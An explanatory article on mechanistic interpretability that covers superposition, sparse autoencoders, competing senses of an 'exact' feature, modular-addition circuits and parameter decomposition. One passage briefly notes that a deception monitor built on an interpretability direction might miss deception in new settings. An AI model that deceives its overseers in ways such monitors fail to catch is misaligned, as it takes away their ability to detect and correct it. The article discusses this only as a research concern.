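# Whether interpretability features must be exact units of a network's computation

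## Features, directions and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Training sets the numbers inside a network automatically but doesn't produce a description of its parts, so researchers have to work one out afterwards. They usually describe the network in terms of features, which are properties or variables, such as "this text is in French", that they claim the network represents. To find features in language models, they often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that approximates the internal state of the first as a sum of a few learned patterns. The approximation is never perfect, and researchers disagree about how much that matters and about whether a feature has to be a unit the network itself computes with to explain anything.

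### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of learned weights and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. One common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), then computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token at every layer. An activation with two entries could be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the same geometry applies in a space with that many dimensions.

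A direction here is a fixed vector of length one in this space. Multiplying an activation and a direction entry by entry and adding the products gives how far the activation extends along that direction. The activation (3, 4) extends 3 along the direction (1, 0) and 5 along (0.6, 0.8). Interpretability researchers read that number as the strength of a feature.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give a reason to expect features to be directions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They argue that most of a network's computation consists of linear operations, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction. The claim that features are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, which has a weak form (many features are directions) and a strong form (all are).

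### Why single neurons mix unrelated things

The coordinate axes are directions too, and in a layer with a ReLU each axis corresponds to one neuron. A few neurons stand for a single feature, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

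Polysemantic neurons can arise in several ways. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a rotation is enough. If two features lie on the axes of two neurons and both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, although the two directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. The training objective can also favour polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature, and falls to about 0.7 if it fires for two.

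A third explanation, superposition, is the one that has shaped the field. It holds that the network stores more features than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) appeals to the pigeonhole principle, by which not every feature can have its own neuron if there are more features than neurons.

### Three features in two dimensions

Picture a clock face with three arrows of equal length running from the centre to 12, 4 and 8. Let the arrow at 12 stand for French text, the one at 4 for cookery and the one at 8 for law. The page has two dimensions, so the arrows cannot all be at right angles. They sit 120 degrees apart, and the overlap between any two of them (the product described above) is −½. A reading taken along one arrow therefore picks up something from the other two:

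reading for a feature = its own strength + the sum, over the other features, of (overlap × strength)

The second term is the interference. The table shows its effect in three cases, with and without a ReLU to clean up the readings.

| Features present | Activation | Readings: French, cookery, law | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French at 2 | (0, 2) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| French at 2, cookery at 1 | (0.87, 1.5) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 |
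| All three at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, all the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the readout is exact. With French and cookery both present, the readout for French is too weak and cookery is missing. With all three features present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as if none were present. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder could distinguish having all three features from having none.

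So the arrangement is useful only if features seldom occur together. Researchers call such features sparse. Shi and colleagues analyze an even smaller case, in which two features point in opposite directions along one dimension. Each feature is present independently with probability p, and a ReLU readout fails only when both are present, which happens with probability p². The readout recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% for features present 1% of the time. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are.

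Networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. With dense features, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces have room for far more features, because the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They suggested that real networks are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". In that picture, each feature is a neuron in the imagined larger network, and there is a definite list of features to find. But they also warned that it was very unclear how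 much of the toy results would generalise.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long unknown list, one might recover the list by looking for a set of directions that can rebuild any activation using only a few at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) takes this approach, as do Bricken and colleagues, who worked independently at the same time. Mathematicians already knew the problem as sparse dictionary learning, so the list of directions is called the dictionary.

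An SAE has two layers. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give equations that amount to the following. For an activation x,

encoder: fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

decoder: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

loss: the average over many activations of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

Each i from 1 to n is one latent, and n is usually much larger than the number of entries in x. The encoder compares x with the weights eᵢ, adds a bias aᵢ and outputs a strength fᵢ that is zero or positive. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction dᵢ by its strength, adds up the results and adds a constant vector b to produce the reconstruction x̂. The first term of the loss is the squared error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, scaled by λ. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise training could shrink every strength and lengthen every direction,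 bringing the penalty close to zero without changing the reconstruction.

Researchers want few latents to have a strength above zero on a given input. The number that do is called L0. Because L0 changes in whole-number steps, it provides no useful gradient for training, so the loss penalises the sum of the strengths instead.

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that many researchers prefer to call the learned units of an SAE "latents" because "feature" already has several meanings. Whether a latent corresponds to a feature of the network is a separate question.

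Suppose an SAE for the clock-face example already has the correct dictionary, which consists of exactly the three arrows. Its encoder weights are the same three arrows, its biases are zero and λ is 0.1. French at 2 and cookery at 1 produce the activation (0.87, 1.5). Given this activation, the encoder outputs the strengths 1.5, 0 and 0, so L0 is 1. The decoder returns 1.5 times the French arrow, which is (0, 1.5). The error is (0.87, 0), and its square is about 0.75. The penalty is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, so the loss is about 0.90.

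Strengths of 2, 1 and 0 would have rebuilt the activation perfectly, with a sparsity penalty of 0.30. Strengths of 3, 2 and 1 would also have rebuilt it perfectly, since adding equal amounts of all three arrows changes nothing, and only their higher penalty of 0.60 makes the first set preferable. An SAE can have the right directions and still get the strengths wrong, because no choice of encoder weights gives the correct strengths for every pair of features in this layout. The correct strength for French follows one linear rule when cookery is also present and another when law is, but a single weighted sum with a ReLU can match only one of these rules.

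The usual summary of reconstruction error over a whole dataset is explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations. A value of 65% means the squared errors add up to 35% of the activations' total squared distance from their mean.

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of part of a network from that part's input, while an SAE learns to reconstruct the activation it is given.

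Researchers intervene on the network to learn what a latent does, as opposed to when it is active. In ablation, they set the latent's strength to zero and run the rest of the network. In patching, they replace an internal value with the value from the same place on a different input. In steering, they hold a latent's strength artificially high or low and observe how the output changes.

### From neurons to latents

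Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, made the case for SAEs using about the simplest language model they could not already explain. It was a transformer, the standard design for such models, with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs of many sizes on 8 billion of its activations and looked most closely at one with 4,096 latents. One of the researchers scored latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it represented. He scored the latents in slices from weak to strong activity, and their median was 12. The team counted any score above 8 as quite interpretable.

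One latent tracked Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and no single neuron resembled the latent. Ablating it made the network worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is better evidence than the activation pattern, because an SAE is trained only on activations, not on how the network later uses them, so its training could not have optimized for a sensible downstream effect. However, Bricken and colleagues said they picked the latents in these detailed studies for ease of analysis. Across the whole layer, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions kept 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction.

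Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues repeated the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model, using dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. Others were very specific. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the team set it to ten times its highest observed activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

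Neither paper presented its method as exact. Templeton and colleagues wrote of an "approximate decomposition" of the activations. Bricken and colleagues called the SAE a "weak dictionary learning algorithm" and chose it over stronger ones partly because it can handle very large datasets. Their other reason was that a strong enough algorithm might find features that are present in the activations but that the network cannot read. Recovering sparse features exactly from fewer dimensions is, in general, computationally intractable, and the network is certainly not doing it. An SAE's encoder is about as simple as one of the network's own layers, so they hoped it would find roughly what the network can find, in which case an approximate method might track the network's own units better than an exact one.

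Bricken and colleagues left open whether their sparse autoencoder had found the exact features they were looking for. Its latents matched their interpretations less consistently when only weakly active, which the researchers took as a possible sign that a learned direction sits at a slight angle to the one they wanted to find. But a second network, trained from a different random start, yielded an Arabic latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the original's, which suggested to them that features exist in some sense beyond a single model. They were agnostic about whether networks are fundamentally composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

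## What it would mean for a feature to be an exact unit

Whether an SAE has found a network's exact features depends on what "feature" and "exact" mean, and researchers use both words in several ways. A list of directions can reproduce every activation perfectly and still leave out the variables the network computes with.

### Three uses of the word "feature"

In a February 2026 essay, Lawrence Chan, an AI alignment researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong as LawrenceC, distinguished three uses of "feature". He writes that interpretability researchers, when asked for a definition, tend to say that features are the computational primitives of the algorithm the network implements. A computational primitive is a variable that the network's later operations use.

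This answer rests on an analogy with reverse-engineering software, set out in an essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of interpretability papers. A running program acts on a stretch of memory that its programmers think of as separate, named variables. A reverse engineer doesn't have the names and must first work out where each variable begins and ends. In the analogy, an activation is the stretch of memory, and finding features means dividing it into variables.

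There is a right answer about what a program's units are because somebody chose its variables, but nobody chose a network's variables. Chan objects to the definition because a network may not "truly" implement any single clean algorithm, and researchers might be unable to find or understand the algorithm even if it did. He and his colleagues needed several attempts to explain how one layer multiplies two numbers in a tiny network that does modular addition. As far as he knows, every feature that researchers can definitively call a true primitive comes from a toy model trained on an algorithmic task.

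Chan thinks that in practice people use "feature" more loosely, to mean a salient property of the input that the network represents and that they can manipulate to change the network's behaviour in a sensible way. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is a feature in this sense. But the effect of steering it doesn't show that any later layer uses a variable for the bridge, since steering strongly along one direction could change several other variables at once.

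Theorists often simply assume that features exist. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the features are the entries of the input, so the researchers know the full list before training begins. French, cookery and law in the clock-face example were features of this kind.

These uses support different conclusions. Lewis Smith, in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), points out that a network might only manipulate variables in superposition, many of which match nothing a person would recognise. Its primitives would then not all be interpretable. A feature could also be interpretable without being a primitive, if people can detect and steer a property for which the network has no variable. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, avoid the ambiguity by defining a feature purely geometrically, as any subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent).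 Whether a feature means anything must then be settled by further evidence.

### From memorised inputs to true primitives

Chan's main claim is that features range from memorised inputs to true primitives. He illustrates it with an imaginary image classifier that has to name blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. One layer represents the object's colour and shape, and the next layer uses both to assign a name. In the example, researchers have examined the classifier on twenty images.

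They could describe the first of these layers with two features, colour and shape, which in the software analogy recovers the program's variables. They could also use four features, one for each kind of object. Chan likens this to equivalence partitioning, in which a software tester divides the possible inputs into groups that should behave alike and tests each group. Or they could use twenty features, one for each image, which amounts to checking a program by running it on every input. A rewritten program that gives the right output on every input is a correct copy, whatever variables it contains. But a classifier that will later see other images has more possible inputs than these twenty.

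The description an SAE finds may depend on its size. Chan considers it "not implausible" that a small dictionary would contain the two properties, a larger one the four classes, and a very large one a separate latent for each image. Each step would make the latents sparser, and the last would bring the reconstruction error to zero. This is a conjecture about an imaginary network, but it suggests that an SAE can improve on sparsity and reconstruction error without coming closer to the network's variables.

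### Four senses of "exact"

A description of a layer is lossless if it reconstructs every activation exactly. Reconstruction error measures how far an SAE falls short of this. But losslessness alone doesn't pick out any units. The activation (3, 4) is 3 along the first axis plus 4 along the second. If we rotate the axes by about 53 degrees, the same activation is 5 along (0.6, 0.8) plus 0 along (−0.8, 0.6). Rotating by any other angle also gives a lossless description, and the same is true in thousands of dimensions. The individual neurons are a lossless description too, even though many of them are polysemantic.

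A description is unique if no rival does as well by the same standard. Changes that make no real difference, such as listing the directions in another order, don't produce rivals. Uniqueness therefore depends on the standard and on what researchers can do to the network. Joshi and colleagues define an equivalence class as all the hypotheses that cannot be distinguished using the available observations and experiments. Evidence can establish which class is correct, but not which member of it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, two dictionaries might fit a store of recorded activations equally well but make different predictions about interventions. Interpretable latents don't prove uniqueness either, they add, since a rival dictionary's latents might be just as easy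 to label.

A feature is indivisible if it doesn't split into simpler ones. Engels, Michaud and colleagues define a multidimensional feature as reducible if it breaks down into lower-dimensional features that either vary independently or never occur together, and as irreducible otherwise. Points spread evenly around a circle form an irreducible feature. Knowing one coordinate narrows down the other, so the two are not independent, and both are nonzero on most of the circle, so they do occur together. This remains true however the axes are rotated. A single SAE latent has only one direction and can't split into anything of lower dimension, so it is automatically irreducible. Saying that a latent for blue eggs is made up of "blue" and "egg" would require a different notion of a part.

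Finally, a feature can be exact in the sense that the network uses it, which is the sense behind the definition of features as computational primitives. The network uses a feature if the weights of a later layer pick out the feature's direction and changing the feature's strength has the corresponding effect on what follows. Researchers can measure reconstruction and compare dictionaries using recorded activations alone, but to find out what the network uses, they have to examine the later layers' weights or run those layers.

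Running these tests doesn't settle everything either. Joshi and colleagues consider a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If researchers can predict refusals from the activations at some layer, they have shown that refusal is decodable there, but not that the network computes it there or even uses it. If they can cause refusals by changing those activations, they have shown that the change works under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the mechanism of refusal or that the same change would work on a new kind of attack. So a feature can satisfy Chan's looser definition, represented and open to manipulation, without being a computational primitive.

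### Eggs and cubes in numbers

A simple version of Chan's classifier shows how a feature can be an exact unit in one of these senses but not another. Suppose the layer has two entries. The first is 1 for blue and −1 for red, and the second is 1 for eggs and −1 for cubes. The four kinds of object give the activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are the corners of a square. In the next layer, one neuron reads the first entry and another reads the second, so the network uses colour and shape.

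Now suppose we train an SAE with four latents on this layer. An SAE's strengths can't be negative, so a dictionary of properties needs separate latents for blue, red, egg and cube, with directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A dictionary of classes has one latent for each corner, such as (0.71, 0.71) for blue eggs. Both dictionaries rebuild all four objects perfectly, but each object needs two active latents in the property dictionary and only one in the class dictionary. The strengths for each object add up to 2 with properties and √2 (about 1.41) with classes. With λ at 0.1, the sparsity penalty is 0.20 for properties and 0.14 for classes, so training favours the classes even though the network uses the properties.

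If the four objects are equally common, the class dictionary is the only best one. By symmetry, the SAE's constant vector is zero. The strengths that rebuild an activation then can't add up to less than the activation's length, because no route between two points is shorter than the straight line. They add up to exactly that length only if every active latent points in the same direction as the activation. So the class dictionary is lossless and, by the SAE's standard, unique, but its latents are not the variables that the next layer reads.

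Requiring units to be indivisible doesn't single out colour and shape as the units. Under the definition of Engels and colleagues, the plane of colours and shapes is reducible, but in two different ways. It splits into colour and shape because they vary independently. It also splits into its two diagonals, one running from blue eggs to red cubes and the other from blue cubes to red eggs, because every object lies on only one of them, so the two never occur together. Vector addition doesn't settle which split is right. The blue-egg activation (1, 1) is the sum of blue, (1, 0), and egg, (0, 1), but blue is equally the sum of half a blue egg and half a blue cube.

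The choice matters only when an activation leaves the four corners. Suppose a researcher steers the layer by raising the colour of a blue egg from 1 to 2. In the table, a class strength of 1 means an ordinary object of that class.

| Object | Activation | Properties | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue egg | (1, 1) | blue 1, egg 1 | blue egg 1 |
| Blue cube | (1, −1) | blue 1, cube 1 | blue cube 1 |
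| Blue egg with colour at 2 | (2, 1) | blue 2, egg 1 | blue egg 1.5, blue cube 0.5 |

The class dictionary still reconstructs (2, 1) perfectly, as 1.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, −1). But it represents a change in colour as 1.5 times the blue-egg latent plus 0.5 times the blue-cube latent. The shape has not changed, and the neuron that reads shape still receives 1. Anyone using the blue-cube latent to detect cubes would get a false alarm at half strength, and the zero reconstruction error would not reveal the problem.

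Whether this counts as a misdescription depends on the next layer. Suppose instead that the next layer had one neuron for each class. The neuron for blue eggs could compute ReLU(colour + shape − 1), which is 1 for blue eggs and 0 for the other three kinds. This network reads the layer along the diagonals, so the class latents would be much better candidates for its variables. Yet the activations are the same four points, so an SAE would learn the same dictionary for both networks, and that dictionary would match what only one of them uses.

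Larger networks can give the class dictionary a further advantage. In Chan's example the classifier also represents minor properties, such as whether the surface is furry. Suppose only blue eggs are furry, and a third entry is 0.5 for them and 0 for everything else. The four activations no longer lie in one plane, so four class latents can reconstruct them all but one direction for colour and one for shape can't. The class dictionary is now better at reconstruction as well as sparser, although colour and shape still account for most of what the network does.

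### Features of the model and features of the dataset

If two networks can share a layer's activations but use them differently, we can distinguish them only by their weights. Stefan Heimersheim, in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* (2024), wants real features to be a property of the model's weights, so that a person could recognise them without access to the full dataset. He calls these model-features. He worries that an SAE may find a direction only because a concept is common in the data, whether or not the network uses that concept.

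Heimersheim suggests a test in which someone has to tell five latents from an SAE apart from five made-up ones with similar properties. They may look at the network and run an individual prompt, but not consult the dataset. This would be easy in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, because training visibly fits the weights to the features' directions. He thinks SAEs succeed on those networks because the networks' only task is to compress features and an SAE's task is also a kind of compression, so the two naturally arrive at the same directions. A language model has a different task, so the directions that compress its activations best may not be the ones it uses in its computation.

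Heimersheim's main example is a thought experiment in which researchers train a language model on The Pile, a large public collection of text, with Wikipedia removed. They then train an SAE on the model's activations on text that includes Wikipedia. Heimersheim expects some of the latents to be about Wikipedia, perhaps its citation syntax or its neutral style. He would not call these features of the model, because the model wasn't trained on Wikipedia and so has no direction dedicated to it. The details are debatable, since other websites also have citations and neutral prose, and a cleaner case would need a concept that occurs nowhere in the training text. But the distinction doesn't depend on these details, because a direction can stand out when the data cluster along it, even if no weights are tuned to it.

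Heimersheim doesn't mind if an SAE misses a model-feature because the relevant concept is absent from its training text, since the model-feature still exists. He also doesn't think that training the SAE on the network's own training data would remove the problem, because a concept that is common there is likely, but not certain, to be one the network uses. He cares about the difference because he expects explanations in terms of model-features to generalise better. For instance, a deception monitor might rely on a direction that fits the deception in its training examples but miss deception elsewhere.

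It may be possible to look for model-features experimentally. Theoretical work on superposition suggests that a network has to clean up interference between features, so it would treat their directions differently from arbitrary ones. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this in an interim report by pushing activations a short distance and measuring the change in output. Small pushes had little effect, as predicted. Pushes along the difference between two real activations changed the output at a shorter distance than pushes in a random direction. Heimersheim calls such differences a poor man's model-features. They are a proxy for model-features, and the result doesn't identify individual ones.

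The evidence for SAE latents on this kind of test is harder to interpret. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) measured how much pushes along various directions changed a language model's next-token predictions. Latents from sparser SAEs (those with a lower L0) had more influence. Researchers choose how sparse to make an SAE when they train it, so the effect can't simply reflect a fixed list of units in the network. Latents from "end-to-end" SAEs, whose training also takes account of the network's later computation, had no stronger effect than those from ordinary ones. The results also depend on the baseline, as reconstruction errors had seemed to have an abnormally large effect on predictions until the researchers compared them with a better set of directions.

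### When cases are enough

In early 2024 Chan argued that SAEs would not be useful if they only sorted inputs into cases. He now thinks this was partly right. When a network has true primitives, an explanation built from other features will probably generalise differently from the network. The blue egg with its colour at 2 is a small example.

But sorting inputs into cases also saves work. Suppose researchers want to know whether the classifier resists images designed to fool it. If they can confirm that its internal behaviour is similar within each of the four classes and different between them, they can examine four cases instead of every possible image. Software testers and people who write formal proofs that a program is correct do this routinely. The saving depends on that confirmation and extends only to inputs that belong to one of the cases, so checking the four ordinary corners would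 not show how the classifier behaves at (2, 1).

Celebrities' birth dates follow no rule, so a network that outputs them correctly has presumably memorised them, and a separate feature for each fact may correctly describe what it does. Chan also argues that where researchers can verify a network's behaviour on a large class of inputs, the class can be the right level of detail even if some compact algorithm produces the behaviour.

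When arguments about features become confused, he advises going back to the computation and asking which components would appear in a compact description of it that suits one's purpose. For example, someone who offers a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis should check whether the features in the counterexample are the only ones that could describe the network's behaviour. He is content for "feature" to mean something other than a primitive, as long as everyone involved knows which meaning is being used.

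Heimersheim also allows for this. Researchers who treat SAE latents as a handy tool for describing and steering activations, without claiming they are the network's own units, don't need to show that the weights single them out. He asks for that evidence from people who say that the network itself understands the world in terms of these features.

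## Where exact units have been found or sought

The best candidates for exact units come from small networks trained on modular addition. This works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock because the count starts again after 12.

### Modular addition

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained networks to add modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. Each network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and scores each of the 59 possible answers. There are only 3,481 possible input pairs, so researchers can run each network on all of them.

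The network places the numbers on a circle. It represents a number x by cos(kx) and sin(kx), and it chooses k so that counting through all 59 numbers goes round the circle a whole number of times. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and a trigonometric identity does this using only the waves for the separate numbers:

cos(k(a + b)) = cos(ka) cos(kb) − sin(ka) sin(kb)

A similar identity gives the sine. The score for each answer c is then roughly cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. If the numbers went round the circle only once, neighbouring answers would be 6 degrees apart and would score almost the same. The main network in the study used four values of k, which take the numbers round the circle 12, 18, 21 and 22 times. If all four counted equally, the correct answer would score 4 and each of its neighbours would score about −1.4.

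Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and their colleagues described these waves in 2023 in a one-layer transformer. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a layer of neurons that works on each token separately. The researchers found waves for a and b going into the MLP and waves for a + b coming out. They argued that the MLP multiplied the sines and cosines, as the identity requires, and checked this on every possible input. From this they learned what the MLP computed but not how, since a single ReLU neuron can't multiply its inputs.

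Based on his work on other toy networks, Chan later conjectured a mechanism for multiplication that uses the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. For 3 and 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. A group of ReLU neurons can approximate the squaring function with connected line segments, so a network could multiply two numbers by taking the difference between two approximate squares.

Meanwhile, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues had found that some networks avoid multiplication altogether. If attention always gives the two numbers equal weight, the network simply averages their waves:

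(cos(ka) + cos(kb))/2 = cos(k(a − b)/2) × cos(k(a + b)/2)

The last factor already contains a + b, but at half the needed frequency, so the MLP only has to double the frequency. Zhong and colleagues also confirmed this by running every input, but they too left the inside of the MLP unexplained.

Yip and colleagues worked out how the MLP doubles the frequency in networks of this second kind. Each neuron responds mainly to one value of k and has a phase φ, which determines where on the circle it is active. The weights leading from the neuron to the answers have a phase of almost exactly 2φ. Apart from a factor that all the neurons share, a neuron with weight w contributes this much to the score of answer c:

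w × ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ)

The phases are spread fairly evenly round the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral, in the way that a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve, and the integral has the right value:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π

The ReLU makes the doubling possible because it cuts off the negative half of a wave, leaving a shape that contains a wave of twice the frequency. The output phases of 2φ select that wave.

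In the main network, the neurons' sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5% of the integral's typical size, depending on the frequency. From the weights alone, without running every input, the researchers could prove only that the error was no more than 48% to 70%. They also trained 150 more networks from other random starts. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights. The researchers examined each frequency in each of those 100 networks separately, and in 82% of these cases all the measured errors were below 10%.

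The integral also omitted a weaker wave that most neurons carry at twice their main frequency. Without it, all the answers score nearly the same when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is close to zero. Yip and colleagues found that the wave raises the score of the correct answer specifically in those cases. They used it to explain why the formula of Zhong and colleagues, which relies on averaging, explained 86% of the variance in the main network's scores, whereas the original cos(k(a + b − c)) explained 98%. For most neurons, the main frequency explained over 96% of the variance in the input, so it would have been easy to dismiss the rest as noise.

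The account of the operation changed, but the sines and cosines remained part of it. There is strong evidence that the network uses them as variables, because the weights on both sides of the MLP are organised around them. But identifying them didn't show what the MLP did with them. The accounts also don't all describe the same network, since Nanda and colleagues studied one that had learned its own attention, and Yip and colleagues tested the integral only on networks with constant attention.

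For each k, the exact unit is the circle traced by the sine and cosine, not a single direction. The sine and cosine span a plane, and the neurons respond to directions at angles all the way around it, so a different pair of axes in the same plane would describe the computation equally well.

### Splitting the weights into components

Yip and colleagues describe their approach as highly labour intensive, and they had to know the task to use it. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find a network's units automatically by splitting its weights, whereas an SAE splits its activations. The first version appeared in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), co-written by Stefan Heimersheim, the researcher who wanted features to be a property of the weights.

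The method writes all the network's weights W as a sum of components, each of which is itself a full set of weights:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

The aim is for each input to need only a few components. For each input, the method runs the network and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then adds together a fixed number of the components with the highest estimates and runs the input again on this partial network. Training adjusts the components to bring the partial network's output closer to the original output and the sum of all the components closer to the original weights. It also penalises components that spread over more layers than necessary or have a high rank. A rank-one matrix is the simplest kind because it reads its input along one direction and writes its output along one direction.

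In a toy network with known features, each component matched one feature. Later versions of the method have recovered known mechanisms in toy networks when those mechanisms spread over several neurons or layers, overlapped in superposition, or needed more than one dimension.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the compute the method needs and replaced the step of choosing a fixed number of components. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents. A second network predicts each subcomponent's importance on each input, a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1, so a subcomponent with an importance of 1 is unchanged, while one with an importance of 0 can be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1. If the output still matches the original under many random scalings, the subcomponents with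 low importance were unnecessary for that input.

The current version is adversarial parameter decomposition, from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026). Besides using random scalings, it searches for the scalings that damage the output most and trains the decomposition to withstand them. To show why the test must be this strict, the paper describes a useless decomposition that would pass an easier one. It has a component for each training text, which produces the right output for that text on its own and is marked as important only there. One last component makes up the difference between the sum of these and the original weights. This decomposition sums exactly to the original weights and reproduces every output using one component per text, but it is a lookup table that contains no information about how the network works. It fails the stricter test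 because partly switching on the components for other texts ruins the output.

The sum guarantees only one of the previous section's senses of exactness, losslessness, and only for the weights, not the activations. Bushnaq and colleagues ensure this by defining a remainder for each weight matrix as whatever the subcomponents leave out. An SAE would be lossless in the same way if its reconstruction error were one of its terms. The important question is whether the network can work without the remainder, so training keeps the remainder small and treats it as unimportant on every input.

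The sum doesn't make the components unique. In the eggs-and-cubes example, one neuron in the next layer reads colour and another reads shape. We can split their weights into a colour part and a shape part. We can also split them into a part that reads colour + shape and a part that reads colour − shape, because

colour = ½(colour + shape) + ½(colour − shape)

shape = ½(colour + shape) − ½(colour − shape)

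Both splits add up to the original weights exactly. For a blue egg, with colour 1 and shape 1, colour − shape is zero, so only the first part of the second split is active. For a blue cube, only the other part is active. The second split therefore needs one part per object where the first needs two, and a search for the fewest parts would choose it, although neither neuron reads along those diagonals. Testing every combination of ablations wouldn't help, because the idle part contributes nothing at any strength. Even a method that works on the weights can depend on the data used. If colour and shape varied freely in strength, nearly every object would need both parts under either split, and the diagonals would lose their advantage.

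Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards but the largest model anyone has decomposed as a whole in this way. They split 24 weight matrices into subcomponents, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens into activations and activations into predictions. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents were used, and processing a typical token required 205.

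The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. The last column gives the share of its total training computation that the original model had used when it predicted text as well as the decomposed model does.

| Weights used | Prediction loss | Training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
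| Only subcomponents with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

So the remainder matters little, but the claim that each token needs only a few subcomponents is much more approximate. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million latents that recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though they note that comparisons between different models are uncertain.

The decomposition does worse against an intensive search for damaging ablations. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Evidently the model needs some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents. The researchers would like more robustness but not complete robustness, since a strong enough search can add up small amounts of interference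 from parts of the network that hardly matter for the input. They have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

They have better evidence that the number of units isn't an artefact of the method. When they varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than the 10,000 above), while the number of active latents in transcoders grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. A method that split features more finely whenever more subcomponents were available couldn't produce a stable count, though a stable count doesn't prove that each run finds the same subcomponents.

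Rank-one pieces aren't necessarily indivisible either. Some seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activation's component along the direction they read was positive or negative. The current version of the method also penalizes subcomponents that are important too often, which encourages the two computations to separate into different subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that this penalty is the best choice, and say that the field lacks a principled measure of how simple a component is.

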